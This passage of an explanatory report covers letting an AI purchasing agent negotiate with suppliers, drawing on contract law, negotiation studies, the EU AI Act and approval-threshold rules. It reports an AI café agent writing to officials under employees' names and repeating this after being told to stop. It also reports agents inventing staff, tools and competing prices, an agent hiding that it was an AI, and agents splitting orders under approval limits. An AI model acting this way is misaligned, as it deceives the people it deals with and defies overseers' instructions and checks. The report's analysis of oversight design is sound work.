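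The court also found that the developer had not authorized the chatbot to express intentions on its behalf, according to Sixth Tone. The pump maker would have a harder time arguing this because it gave its agent an email account for dealing with suppliers and lets it place some orders, whereas the chatbot's developer only offered the public a service that answers questions. The broader statement that AI cannot represent anyone might still help a buyer in China.

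### Liability when talks fail

A company may owe money even if the parties never reach a contract. Here the choice of law makes a large difference.

In *Hoffman v. Red Owl Stores* (1965), a Wisconsin baker wanted to run a supermarket for the Red Owl chain, which assured him that $18,000 would be enough. On Red Owl's advice, he sold his bakery, bought and then sold a small grocery, and put money down on a building site. Red Owl then raised the sum until it had nearly doubled, and the talks collapsed. The two sides had never settled enough details for a contract, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court held Red Owl liable because the baker had reasonably relied on its promises. He could recover what he lost by relying on them, but not the profits he expected from the supermarket. American courts have rarely imposed this kind of liability since, particularly between experienced businesses.

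English law gives a party much more freedom to withdraw from negotiations. In *Walford v Miles* (1992), the sellers of a photographic business agreed to stop talking to other buyers, then sold to one of them. The House of Lords held that a promise to negotiate in good faith is too uncertain to enforce, and that each side may pursue its own interests and withdraw. The would-be buyers kept only £700 in damages for a false statement by the sellers. A promise not to deal with anyone else can bind an English company if the promise has a definite end date and the other side gives something in return.

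Breaking an express promise to negotiate in good faith can be expensive elsewhere. In *SIGA v. PharmAthene* (2013), two drug companies had promised to negotiate a licence in good faith along the lines of a term sheet marked "non-binding". When the drug became more promising, SIGA demanded far better terms. The Delaware Supreme Court held that PharmAthene could claim the profits it would have made from the deal they would otherwise have reached, and the eventual award exceeded $100 million. An agent could easily make a similar promise by writing "we commit to working in good faith towards a 12-month agreement" because it sounds polite.

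In Germany, the Civil Code imposes duties on the parties from the start of negotiations. Either side may still break off talks, even if it knows that the other has spent money in the hope of a deal. But if it led the other to regard the contract as certain and then withdrew without good reason, it is liable, usually for the other side's wasted expenses. If the pump maker's agent told a German seal maker that the signature was a formality, and the seal maker then bought tooling for the pump maker's special size, the pump maker might have to pay for the tooling if it withdrew without good reason.

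### Which of the nine steps could bind the pump maker

Steps 4 and 5 are disclosures, so they can be commitments even though they create no duty to buy.

| Step | Could it bind the pump maker? |
|---|---|
| 1. First email | No, if it only asks a question. |
| 2. Request for quotation | Normally no. A promise to choose the lowest quote could. |
| 3. Supplier's quotation | No. It may be an offer, but the pump maker has not accepted it. |
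| 4. Yearly volumes | Past figures create no duty to buy. "We will take this many" might. |
| 5. Drawings | Sending them creates no duty to buy. |
| 6. Bargaining | Yes. A definite proposal or an "agreed" can complete a contract. |
| 7. Samples, checks and listing | Possibly. Paid samples need an order, and special tooling may lead to a claim if talks fail. |
| 8. Promise for 12 months | Yes, if the agent has actual or apparent authority or the company later adopts the promise. |
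| 9. First signed order | Yes. |

The agent has so far taken only steps 1 and 2, so it has almost certainly not bound the company. The greatest legal risk comes at step 6, where bargaining can turn into the promise in step 8 without anyone noticing. A limit that applied only to signed orders would not cover this risk.

### How US federal purchasing separates talking from binding

The US government has long let many officials talk to suppliers but only a few make commitments on its behalf. The Federal Acquisition Regulation sets the rules for most federal purchasing. The government began rewriting it in 2025, and agencies started applying the new text part by part, so the current wording may differ from the earlier codified text described here.

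That text encouraged exchanges with industry from the time an agency identified a need. Officials could hold conferences, do market research and meet possible suppliers one-on-one. If such a meeting dealt substantially with contract terms, the contracting officer was supposed to take part. Only contracting officers could sign contracts for the government, and only within the authority delegated to them in writing. Agencies had to make information about those limits readily available to the public.

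Suppliers bear the risk if an official exceeds these limits. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), local officials told Idaho farmers that a government insurer would cover their reseeded wheat. A published regulation excluded reseeded wheat, and drought destroyed the crop. The US Supreme Court held that the insurer did not have to pay, because anyone who deals with the government must find out whether its representative has authority. Apparent authority, which could bind the pump maker, generally does not bind the federal government.

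The pump maker can divide the work the same way, but it would not have this legal protection. Its agent could talk freely, the manager could join once the talks turn to terms, and only the manager would sign. The company would also have to tell suppliers about this arrangement, because they have no duty to look up a private company's rules. The federal procedure for unauthorized commitments is another useful model. Under the earlier text, a senior official could approve such a deal afterwards only if, among other conditions, the government had received a benefit, the price was fair and money was available.

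### Software that checks for commitments

*Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) describes software that could enforce such a division. A layer called an "agent mesh" sits between a company's agents and everything they act on, including outside suppliers. The company writes rules for what its agents may do, and the mesh checks each action against them before it takes effect. The mesh can let a message through, block it, remove part of it or pause it for a person to review.

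In one procurement example, one agent negotiates, one studies the market and one tracks stock. The negotiating agent needs confidential information, such as price limits and stock levels, to bargain well, but must not reveal it to suppliers. When the agent drafts a reply, the mesh checks the recipient, whether the reply contains restricted information, and whether the exchange is exploratory or a binding commitment. If the draft reveals that a key component has nearly run out, the mesh can block the reply or remove that sentence.

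Suppose a supplier then proposes a multi-year exclusive contract that exceeds the agent's limit. The mesh stops the agent and sends the procurement director the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier, the market analysis and the rule that triggered the review. The director can approve, reject or change the deal. Routine reorders go ahead without review. If talks with new suppliers repeatedly come close to the confidentiality limits, another part of the software can lower the amount the agent may commit on its own.

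For the pump maker, this would put a check at step 6, where its order limit is least useful. The mesh could let "Do you make a 40 mm seal?" through and hold back "Agreed, please go ahead". But whether a message is exploratory or binding depends on the whole exchange. "That works for us" may refer to a delivery date or accept an entire offer, so the mesh also has to read the supplier's earlier messages. It should flag incoming confirmations as well, because checking what the agent sends will not catch a contract that arises from the agent's silence.

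Software can check a spending limit exactly, but it needs a trained classifier or a language model to judge what a message means. Luo and Leon-Garcia describe this second kind of check as probabilistic, and they leave open how to specify rules that rely on it. The mesh protects the company only if every relevant message passes through it.

Luo and Leon-Garcia built a prototype with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and ran the supply-chain example 50 times. In half the runs, they showed every agent all the tools but left its permissions unchanged. The agents in these runs proposed 86 actions outside their permissions, and the mesh stopped all of them. This is encouraging for fixed permissions, but the test did not measure whether the mesh can recognise an accidental promise in an email. At the boundary with suppliers, the logs recorded 83 decisions to allow content, 45 to remove part of it and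 none to block it. They do not report how many of those decisions were right.

The supply-chain runs also paused for human review about nine times each on average, but a script approved every request, so the trial did not test whether a real director would notice a bad contract. Luo and Leon-Garcia call the prototype a feasibility demonstration and say their counts are not an evaluation of performance or security. They also did not test how well the agents made purchases. A company that wants certainty about commitments could use a simpler rule alongside the mesh. It would tell suppliers that only a signed purchase order counts as a commitment, and give the agent no way to sign one for a new supplier.

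## What talks can cost before anything is agreed

Non-binding talks can still give away information, upset the pump maker's current supplier, waste other people's time, spread false statements and spoil a later negotiation. The company can repair some of this damage with a phone call, but some of it is permanent.

### What the supplier learns about the buyer

A supplier that knows how much a buyer needs, and how soon, may be able to bargain harder. Liang and Xu (2026) studied this in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, running 9,840 negotiations between AI agents using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. In the 2,160 core negotiations, each model bargained against a copy of itself.

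In the main version of the game, a seller makes a product for $30 a unit and a buyer resells it for $60. They have ten rounds to agree on a quantity and a total payment. The buyer knows whether its average demand is high (80 units) or low (40 units), while the seller knows only that the two are equally likely. Unsold units are worthless, so the best order equals average demand. With that order, the two sides can expect to earn about $2,160 between them if demand is high and $960 if it is low. The payment determines how they split this profit.

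A buyer with high demand may want to hide it, because a seller who knows more money is available can ask for more. But the agents' opening offers usually revealed it. When buyers made the first offer, those with high demand asked for 77.8 units on average and those with low demand asked for 41.6. Revealing demand may have been rational, because in the game-theoretic solution that Liang and Xu used as their benchmark, a buyer who opens also reveals its demand, and a buyer who pretends to need 40 units gets only 40. The pump maker faces a similar trade-off, because suppliers can't offer it a volume discount without knowing its volumes.

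Buyers did much worse when the seller knew they were in a hurry. Liang and Xu told both agents how much of its profit each side would lose with every extra round. Buyers that lost 10% a round, facing sellers that lost 60%, got 71% of the joint profit on average. When those rates were reversed, buyers got 40%. The gap was wider in games among OpenAI's two stronger models, where buyers got about 67% and 26%.

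These figures show what happens to a buyer whose urgency is known. They don't show how much it would gain by hiding that urgency, because both sides always knew about it. The settings that Liang and Xu varied explained only about 15% of the variation in the buyer's share, although patience accounted for nine tenths of that. Even so, the pump maker's agent has little reason to tell a new supplier when the price rise takes effect or how many weeks of seals are left in stock. The company can't take such information back once the agent shares it, but the information does go out of date. A low stock level stops mattering after the next delivery, whereas a yearly volume may stay roughly right for years.

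Software that filters outgoing messages can remove some of these details. A company could also restrict its agent to exchanging only numbers. When Liang and Xu removed free text from the negotiations, the agents still captured 92.8% of the available profit, compared with 95.4% when they could write. That loss is small for a routine purchase, but buyers and suppliers can't establish whether a seal fits a pump by exchanging numbers alone.

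### A first price that weakens later bargaining

A buyer that opens with a high price may find it hard to get a much lower one later. Liang and Xu's results offer some support for this. Among buyers that made the first offer, the opening and final payments had a correlation of 0.862, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. But each payment is the total for the whole order, so buyers with high demand started and finished higher, and the correlation doesn't show that the opening offer caused the result.

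It made little difference who named a price first. Buyers got 54.1% of the profit when they opened and 52.8% when the seller did. The level of the first offer may matter more. As a buyer, Google's Gemini 3 Pro opened at only 4–6% above the seller's cost and kept about 67% of the profit against the top models from OpenAI and Alibaba. Liang and Xu report this pattern but do not claim to have isolated its cause.

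The pump maker's agent has not named a price, and the supplier's opening quotation is 12% below what the company paid before the 9% rise. The agent could still weaken the company's position by explaining why it is looking for a new supplier. A supplier that knows the old price and the rise could quote 5% below the raised price and present this as a saving. The seals would then cost about $186,400 a year, which is more than the company paid before the rise and $28,000 more than the opening quotation.

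The company can partly recover from a bad opening offer. The agent can withdraw the offer if nobody has accepted it, and the company can get a new reference point from another seal maker that hasn't seen the first price. But the original supplier will still remember what the buyer seemed willing to pay.

### Value that agents create and destroy

An agent can also lose money by bargaining badly. Liang and Xu grouped their models into three tiers, with these results in the core negotiations:

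| Tier | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of available profit captured | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-Max) | 100.0% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle (GPT-5-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-32B) | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Baseline (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen2.5-14B) | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The loss-making deals are the most worrying result, because the prompts told every agent to reject them. In 109 of 138 cases, a buyer agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn. GPT-4o-mini was in a loss-making deal in 36.2% of its games and Qwen2.5-14B in 20.0%. They are the only two of the nine models that do not reason step by step before answering. All nine are older than the best models of late 2026, so the risk is probably small for a company with an up-to-date agent. A company that keeps an old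 model because it is cheap needs software that recalculates the profit before the agent accepts a deal.

The agents took 2.98 rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the benchmark solution. Liang and Xu calculate that delay reduced the available profit by 21–34%, but this figure depends on the penalty they imposed for each round. Two agents can exchange offers in seconds, and even a week's delay costs the pump maker at most about $730.

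The choice of model also affected how buyers and sellers split the profit. When models bargained against copies of themselves, buyers kept an average of 40% of it with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. A company that moves its purchasing agent to another developer's model should therefore retest the agent, even if the new model is more capable overall.

Liang and Xu deliberately left out human approval and other safeguards, and an agent that failed to reach a deal earned nothing. The pump maker is in a stronger position because it can keep buying from its current supplier while it negotiates, as long as that supplier is still willing to sell.

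### Alarming the present supplier

The current supplier could learn about the search from a distributor, a shared customer or one of the three seal makers. It might then withdraw the price rise, which would save the pump maker $16,200 a year. But it might also give the pump maker's orders lower priority or offer less generous payment terms. The pump maker is vulnerable to this because it has no other approved source of seals, and testing a new seal and checking its maker could take months.

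Managers often mention competing quotations on purpose when they negotiate with a supplier. They choose the moment and know what else is under discussion with that supplier. If the supplier first hears about the agent's emails to competitors from someone else, the manager can no longer choose the moment and may have to explain a search he or she didn't know about.

This damage is usually repairable. The manager can call the present supplier and explain that the company compares prices after any large increase, which few suppliers will find shocking. The agent can reduce the risk by writing to fewer firms and not naming the present supplier. It should also avoid saying that the company is unhappy with its current seals, because a seal maker could repeat this.

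### Using up the new supplier's time

Suppose a seal maker takes three hours to prepare a quotation. If the pump maker asks three firms, they spend nine hours in total, and at least two of them will probably get no order. Suppliers accept this as part of selling, and buyers have long asked for three quotations. If the agent instead wrote to 300 firms and all of them answered, they would spend 900 hours, almost all of them wasted.

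Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, gives AI agents real businesses to run to test how they treat other businesses. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), it began with seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related firms. The agents chose products, prices and suppliers. The machines took in more than $14,000, but no agent made a meaningful profit, even though staff intervened regularly.

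Its next business was Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco that opened in April 2026. SFist (2026) reports that Andon Labs signed a three-year lease and gave a corporate credit card to Luna, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Luna had to spend less than $100,000 and turn a profit. It got the shop ready for opening day but failed to schedule any staff. Judging by the headline of Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026), it also made some poor purchases.

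Thirteen days after the opening, Luna wrote in *On Running a Real Business* that it made dozens of decisions a day, mostly without human input. These included contacting vendors and ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards. It consulted the people it called "the Board" when a tool broke or it was unsure about strategy. An agent's account of its own work is weak evidence, but Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) also reports that Luna handled vendor relationships. Luna complained of vendors who stopped replying. If agents send many pointless enquiries, more suppliers may start to ignore agents' enquiries, including serious ones.

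Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm. An agent called Mona took charge on 18 April 2026 and sourced the coffee beans, according to Business Today (2026). Mona ran on Google's Gemini and had a budget of $21,000, according to Qahwa World's *The café run by AI just ordered 3,000 pairs of gloves*. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that the café took in 44,000 Swedish kronor, or about $4,700, in its first two weeks. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* (2026) later put sales at more than $5,700, with less than $5,000 of the budget left. One-time setup costs had used up most of the money.

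Mona negotiated contracts with suppliers but managed its orders poorly. It bought 6,000 napkins, 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove, and 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for sandwiches that needed fresh ones. It missed the main wholesaler's deadline five times and had to use an expensive grocery delivery service instead. One of those deliveries came at 5 a.m., and a barista had to come in on his day off. Mona also placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours, which wasted $106 in delivery fees.

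Andon Labs paid for the surplus goods, but its suppliers had to help undo the mistakes. When Mona got an order wrong, it often sent the supplier several emails with the subject "EMERGENCY" to cancel or change it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, objects to this because he considers it unethical to run experiments that take time from people who never agreed to take part. He also criticises Mona's application to the Stockholm police for an outdoor seating permit, which included a sketch of a street the agent had never seen. The police sent the application back for revision.

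Willison compares the café with AI Village, an experiment whose agents angered the programmer Rob Pike by sending him unsolicited thank-you emails. He thinks asking suppliers to correct an unsupervised agent's mistakes is much worse. He argues that such experiments should keep a human operator involved in any outgoing action that affects other people.

Andon Labs is running these trials while agents like these are still uncommon. Its 2025 report says that building safe AI requires real-world data and that the company wants to expose safety problems before they cause widespread harm. Hanna Petersson, a member of its technical team, told AFP that the company wants to see what ethical questions arise when an AI employs people (The Express Tribune, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the San Francisco shop's staff are formally employees of Andon Labs, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections.

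Suppliers have no such protection, so Willison's objection still stands. Andon Labs could also learn a lot without involving suppliers, because a reviewer can spot a bad email before it goes out. In at least one case, a human reviewer stopped an email the agent had written to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The agent proposed a licensing partnership after a vending machine customer pretended to have $1 million to spend on language-processing algorithms. Reviewing drafts can't show how suppliers would respond, but that is a weak reason to send them messages a reviewer knows are mistaken.

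Willison's rule, applied literally to ordinary purchasing, would require a person to approve even the pump maker's three enquiries, which seems too strict for short messages to a sales desk. The rule makes more sense once an agent has made a mistake that a supplier must fix. A person can then send one clear correction instead of several alarmed ones, and offer to pay for any work already done, although payment can't give the supplier back the time it spent.

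The café provides limited evidence about exploratory talks. Mona's emergency emails followed real orders, the best-documented results cover only a few weeks, and there was no similar café with a human manager for comparison. But the emails show that an agent can create more work for a supplier while trying to undo its own mistake.

### False statements in the company's name

Mona also wrote to officials about the café's alcohol licence under the name of an Andon Labs employee, reasoning that they would answer a human faster. After Andon Labs told it to stop, it did so again under another employee's name.

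The 2025 report contains similar fabrications. A vending-machine agent claimed that a dedicated team set its prices and, when asked who was on the team, made up four people with names and job titles. Another agent claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and described it in detail, including its input settings. Andon Labs says nearly all the deception it found was like this, with an agent inventing something to please a customer. A follow-up by Qahwa World adds that agents in earlier pilots lied to suppliers about competitors' prices.

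The pump maker's agent could easily do the same. A supplier may ask for a yearly volume that the agent can't find, or for a competing price to beat. If the agent invents a large volume, the supplier may offer a discount and then withdraw it when the first order is small. If the agent invents a competing offer and the supplier finds out, the supplier has good reason to doubt everything else the company has told it.

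A false statement can also lead to a claim for damages even if the talks never produce a contract, as happened to the sellers in *Walford v Miles*. The company can repair most false statements by correcting them in writing before the supplier relies on them. But someone has to notice the error first, and the supplier usually can't tell that a number is invented. The agent should therefore take volumes and competing prices only from company records. If the records lack the answer, it should say that it doesn't know.

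### Telling suppliers that the sender is an AI

Mona was hiding, among other things, that it was an AI. According to daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna also chose not to tell job candidates that it was an AI when it judged that this would hurt its chances of hiring them. Both agents had a practical reason to keep quiet, and a purchasing agent that wants quick replies could decide to do the same.

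Article 50 of the EU AI Act now restricts this. It requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious. Houthoff's *AI Act* (2026) notes that an amending regulation delayed other parts of the Act, but Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply the EU AI Act's disclosure duty to agents that handle correspondence, negotiate contracts or make purchases. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and whom it is acting for, even when it writes to a company's representative, such as a clerk at a seal maker. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act, but national authorities will probably follow the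 guidelines.

The agent must disclose that it is an AI no later than the first interaction, and whenever someone asks. For email, the Commission suggests a label at the top. It considers neither a vague reference to an "assistant" nor a notice that appears only in the terms and conditions sufficient. A notice that begins "This assistant cannot place orders" protects the pump maker against unwanted contracts but may not satisfy Article 50. A better opening would be "This message comes from an AI system acting for" followed by the company's name.

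The Commission limits the exception for obvious cases to situations that leave almost no doubt that the sender is an AI. A fluent email from a company address doesn't qualify, because a person could easily have written it. The duty also doesn't apply to exchanges between two machines that no person will see, or to messages that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the supplier's main contact. That person must have actually reviewed the message, not just had the chance to.

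The legal duty falls on the provider, which is normally the software vendor if the pump maker bought a finished agent. A company that builds an agent for its own use counts as the provider. Companies outside the EU can also be providers under the Act if people in the EU use their systems' output. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

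Disclosure does little harm to an honest buyer. It may bring fewer or slower replies, but it lets suppliers decide how much effort to put into the enquiry and whether to ask for a human contact. Disclosure also makes a discreet search harder. A human buyer can ask a broker to collect prices without naming the client, but under the Commission's guidelines an agent should name the company it works for. If the pump maker needs to keep its search secret from its present supplier, the agent is the wrong choice for sending enquiries.

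### The pump maker's volumes and drawings

The supplier with the best quotation wants yearly volumes and drawings before it goes further. It needs some idea of quantity to plan production and justify a 12% discount, and it needs to know the space a seal has to fill before it can promise that the seal will fit.

Each pump needs a seal, so a seal maker that knows how many seals the pump maker buys each year can estimate how many pumps it builds. The seal maker may also supply a rival that would be interested in that estimate. The agent could start with a range, such as "between 2,000 and 4,000 a year", which may be precise enough for a first price. It can hold back the exact figure until the supplier seems likely to win the order. Even if that figure leaks, it becomes less useful as the pump maker's sales change.

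Drawings stay useful for much longer, because a pump design may remain in production for many years and owners of the pumps will need new seals throughout. A seal maker with the drawings could take spare-parts business from the pump maker by selling replacements directly to those owners. It could also pass the drawings to a subcontractor, or use what it learned to make a seal for one of the pump maker's competitors. The lost sales could eventually exceed the $37,800 a year that the pump maker hopes to save.

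Once the company has sent drawings to a supplier, it can ask the supplier to delete them but can't check that every copy is gone, so it has more control before it sends them. A confidentiality agreement gives the company a legal claim if the supplier misuses the drawings. It also helps preserve trade-secret protection, which US and EU law give only to information whose owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The agreement is a commitment, so the manager should approve it.

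The pump maker can also send less than the full drawings. A supplier can usually begin with the shaft diameter, the dimensions of the space around the shaft, the liquid, the pressure, the temperature and the speed. A drawing of only that space would reveal far less than drawings of the surrounding pump parts. The agent could offer these details and ask what else the supplier needs, but it shouldn't send the full drawings just because the supplier requires them for a good price.

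## How to set the threshold for human approval

The pump maker's agent shouldn't release drawings without asking, but it would save a manager little time if the manager had to approve every email. The company needs a delegation threshold between these extremes. It can base the threshold on how much money is involved, whether a step can be undone, how well it knows the supplier, what data a step reveals, or how sure the agent is.

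### Five tests

A dollar limit, such as the pump maker's $10,000, is the easiest test to apply. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for agents that deal with other organisations, recommends that agents stop for human review before consequential actions, such as a purchase or bid above a certain value. It recommends this even though the reviews make the system slower.

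Checking whether an action can be undone covers some risks that a spending limit does not. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) points out that whether a company can undo an action depends on the action, not on who approves it. A manager's approval does not make a drawing sent to a supplier any easier to get back. The company can make some actions easier to undo, for example by holding each order for a day before it takes effect.

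Safin and Balta also distinguish fixed checkpoints, where the agent always pauses, from escalation, where the agent decides to stop because it is unsure or outside its scope. The company can turn tests based on money, irreversibility, novelty and data into checkpoints, but a confidence test relies on the agent to judge how sure it is.

For the pump maker, the five tests might look like this:

| Test | Possible limit | What it misses |
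|---|---|---|
| Money | Ask before any order above $10,000. | Emails and drawings, which have no price |
| Irreversibility | Ask before any order or disclosure that the company cannot undo within a day. | A reversible step that the agent repeats hundreds of times |
| Novelty of the supplier | Ask before ordering from a firm outside the approved-supplier list. | An approved supplier that proposes unusual terms |
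| Sensitivity of data | Ask before sending anything marked confidential. | Unmarked facts, such as a low stock level |
| Confidence | Ask when less than 95% sure. | Mistakes that the agent makes confidently |

### Asking whenever a step fails a test

The simplest way to combine the tests is to require approval if a step fails any of them. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment protocol for AI agents, uses a strict version of this rule. Its software runs eight checks on each request and rejects any request that fails one. The checks include a limit on each transaction, permitted hours, a list of approved recipients, and rolling daily, weekly and monthly totals. A purchasing system could send a failed request to the manager instead of rejecting it.

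This rule works well for the drawings. They pass the money test but fail the irreversibility and data tests, so the agent has to ask for approval. The company can also explain the rule in one sentence, and an auditor can check whether the agent followed it.

The rule's main drawback is that every extra test creates more interruptions. If each of five tests independently stopped 4% of harmless steps, together they would stop about 18%. A badly worded test can stop even more. For example, if the novelty test covered all contact with new suppliers, and not just orders and disclosures, it would stop the pump maker's agent at the first email. The rule also treats an order $1 above the limit the same as one $1 million above it.

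### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, propose a more general way to combine conditions. They define a "delegation envelope" as the set of actions that an organisation has authorized in advance. An action belongs in the envelope only if it meets four conditions:

- **Semantic:** The agent has understood the task. For example, it is asking about the right seal for the right pump.
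- **Evidentiary:** The agent relies on information that is current and that the company accepts, such as its own purchasing records.
- **Procedural:** The agent uses a permitted method. It might have to get a signed confidentiality agreement before it sends a drawing.
- **Institutional:** The company's rules give the agent authority to take the step.

The main example is an agent that rebooks a business trip after a meeting has moved. It may act alone if the trip is domestic, the cabin is the same, the fare rises by no more than $200 and the flight data is less than 15 minutes old. Within these limits, the agent can hold a fare and draft a message to the traveller. It asks when the increase is close to the $200 cap, and it may not buy a ticket outside the limits without approval.

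An agent often can't be certain that an action meets all four conditions. Armesto and Kolb therefore let it act only if

P(all four conditions hold) ≥ α(R),

where R is the severity of the action and α is the required confidence, which never falls as severity rises. Correcting the format of a document might need only modest confidence, while a legal commitment would need much more.

The requirement is stricter than it looks because it applies to all four conditions together. If the agent is 95% sure of each and the doubts are independent, it is only about 81% sure that all four hold. To be 90% sure of all four, it would have to be about 97.4% sure of each.

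The envelope also helps the agent decide what to do when it is unsure. If it is unsure of the seal's diameter, it can check the parts list. If its price list is old, it can find a newer one. If it is unsure of its authority, it needs the manager. A single confidence score would not separate these cases, so the agent might ask the manager about something it could look up.

Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework without experiments, and both are executives at a company that develops agents. They leave the choice of α to each organisation, so a company still has to decide whether an enquiry needs 80% or 99% confidence, depending on how serious a mistake would be.

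### A cost rule for asking

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz used decision theory to work out when software should act without being told to. His system, LookOut, read a user's incoming email and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule a meeting. It then opened the calendar, asked the user, or did nothing.

Horvitz compared the expected value of each choice. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action, B the gain from a wanted action and C the loss from an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing. Acting is better than doing nothing when p × B exceeds (1 − p) × C, or

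p > C / (B + C).

If an unwanted action does three times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the software should be at least 75% sure that the user wants the action before it acts. Asking first usually does less good than taking a wanted action straight away, but less harm than taking an unwanted one. The software therefore has two thresholds. It does nothing when its confidence is below the lower one, asks when it is between the two, and acts when it is above the upper one. LookOut's users could set both themselves.

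The same method gives a rule for approvals. Let e be the chance that the agent's step is a mistake, h the share of mistakes the manager would catch, L the loss from a mistake, and K the cost of interrupting the manager and waiting for an answer. If the agent acts without asking, the company can expect to lose e × L. If it asks, the company pays K and still loses (1 − h) × e × L from the mistakes the manager misses. Asking is cheaper when

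K + (1 − h) × e × L < e × L,

which simplifies to

**e × h × L > K.**

Here are two of the pump maker's steps with invented figures:

| Step | e | h | L | e × h × L | K | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send one enquiry | 0.05 | 0.8 | $400 | $16 | $30 | Act |
| Send the drawings | 0.05 | 0.8 | $40,000 | $1,600 | $30 | Ask |

The $400 might be the cost of placating the present supplier if it hears about the enquiry, and the $40,000 might be lost sales of spare parts. The $30 could be $20 for ten minutes of the manager's time plus $10 for a delay of a little over two hours, since waiting costs the pump maker at most about $730 a week. If the manager took a week to answer, K would rise to about $750, but the agent should still ask the manager about the drawings.

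With the table's values for e, h and K, the two sides are equal when L is $750. The manager can therefore tell the agent to ask before any step that could lose more than $750. This limit applies to the possible loss, which can be very different from the price. A $5,000 order for standard, returnable seals might put only $200 at risk, whereas sending the drawings costs nothing and puts $40,000 at risk.

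The company doesn't need exact figures for the drawings. Even if the loss were only $800, the result would be $32 and the agent should ask. The enquiry is a closer case, because if the chance of a mistake were 10% instead of 5%, the result would also be $32 and the agent should ask.

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive a version of this rule that assumes asking always prevents the loss (h = 1). The agent should then act without asking only if its probability of being right is at least 1 − K/L. For the pump maker, that threshold is 92.5% for the enquiry and 99.925% for the drawings. This is one way to specify the rising requirement that Armesto and Kolb leave open.

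Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested a related rule in which agents asked a question only when the expected benefit of the answer outweighed the burden on the user. In a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping, the rule consistently matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives, including fixed confidence thresholds. However, those agents asked what the user wanted, which is different from asking for approval.

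The formula gives a strange answer if the manager hardly reads the requests. If h were 0.01, it would give $20 for the drawings, and the agent would send them without asking. Asking such a manager is nearly useless, but the company should then improve the review or forbid the step. In practice, managers may catch far fewer mistakes than the 80% assumed here.

The formula also does not give the agent permission. *Proactive Service Agents* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on agents that act unprompted, argues that no benefit can make up for missing authorization. In its model, an agent compares costs and benefits only among actions it has verified permission to take, though it may ask for permission it lacks. The $16 result is therefore only a reason for the pump maker to allow enquiries.

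### Split orders and small risks that add up

A limit on single steps fails if an agent can split a large step into small ones. *Compositional Policy Violations* (Kurady, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a purchasing agent that needs approval for any purchase above $100 and may spend no more than $250 a day. It makes three purchases of $90. Each passes the $100 check, but the total of $270 breaks the daily limit. This can happen without any attempt to evade the rule, for example if the agent places an order whenever something runs out. The pump maker's agent could similarly place four orders of $7,500 with approved suppliers and spend $30,000 without asking for approval.

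A total can also change after the software has checked it. Kurady and colleagues give an insurance example in which a manager must review any application with past losses above $250,000. The software checks an application that shows $210,000 in losses and lets it through. A later document adds a $75,000 claim, but the software doesn't repeat the check. At the pump maker, an order might pass at $9,600 and then exceed the limit when the agent adds $700 for freight.

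Agents may also change the facts that a check depends on. In another of the insurance examples, a case with three or more unusual features must go to a person. The software finds four, but later steps merge or dismiss three, each for a plausible reason, so the case goes through with one. A purchasing agent might similarly relabel a drawing as a "dimension sheet" or treat a new firm as a branch of an approved supplier. Kurady and colleagues recommend recalculating the relevant figure from the original records instead of relying on the processed version.

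A running total prevents much of this if the software updates it in time. Two orders that arrive at the same moment could each fit within the remaining budget but together exceed it. AESP avoids this by checking the budget and reserving the money in a single operation, so no other request can come between the two steps.

Companies need to total risks as well as money, so the agent should apply the cost rule to the whole search. One enquiry carries $16 of avoidable loss, which is less than the $30 cost of asking a manager. But if each email carries its own risk, the pump maker's three emails carry $48, and the agent could have asked about all three in a single $30 question. The manager's answer can also cover future enquiries. One approval for up to five a year would cost $30 and cover $80 of avoidable loss.

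Information also adds up, though less obviously. The agent might tell a seal maker the shaft diameter on Monday, the housing dimensions on Wednesday and the materials on Friday. The supplier may then be able to reconstruct much of a drawing that the agent never sent. Armesto and Kolb allow for this by adding conditions on the whole sequence of actions, because an organisation may permit two steps separately but forbid them together. For example, it may let a person draft payments and approve payments, but not draft and approve the same one.

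A company with several agents also has to add up the effects of their actions. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) proposes a shared allowance for the losses that remain after a company has undone what it can. If an action would push the total over the allowance, the software refuses it, even if the agent would normally be allowed to take it. The pump maker could use this if separate agents bought seals, bearings and castings and each sent the same supplier a different part of a pump's design.

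### Agents that misjudge their own confidence

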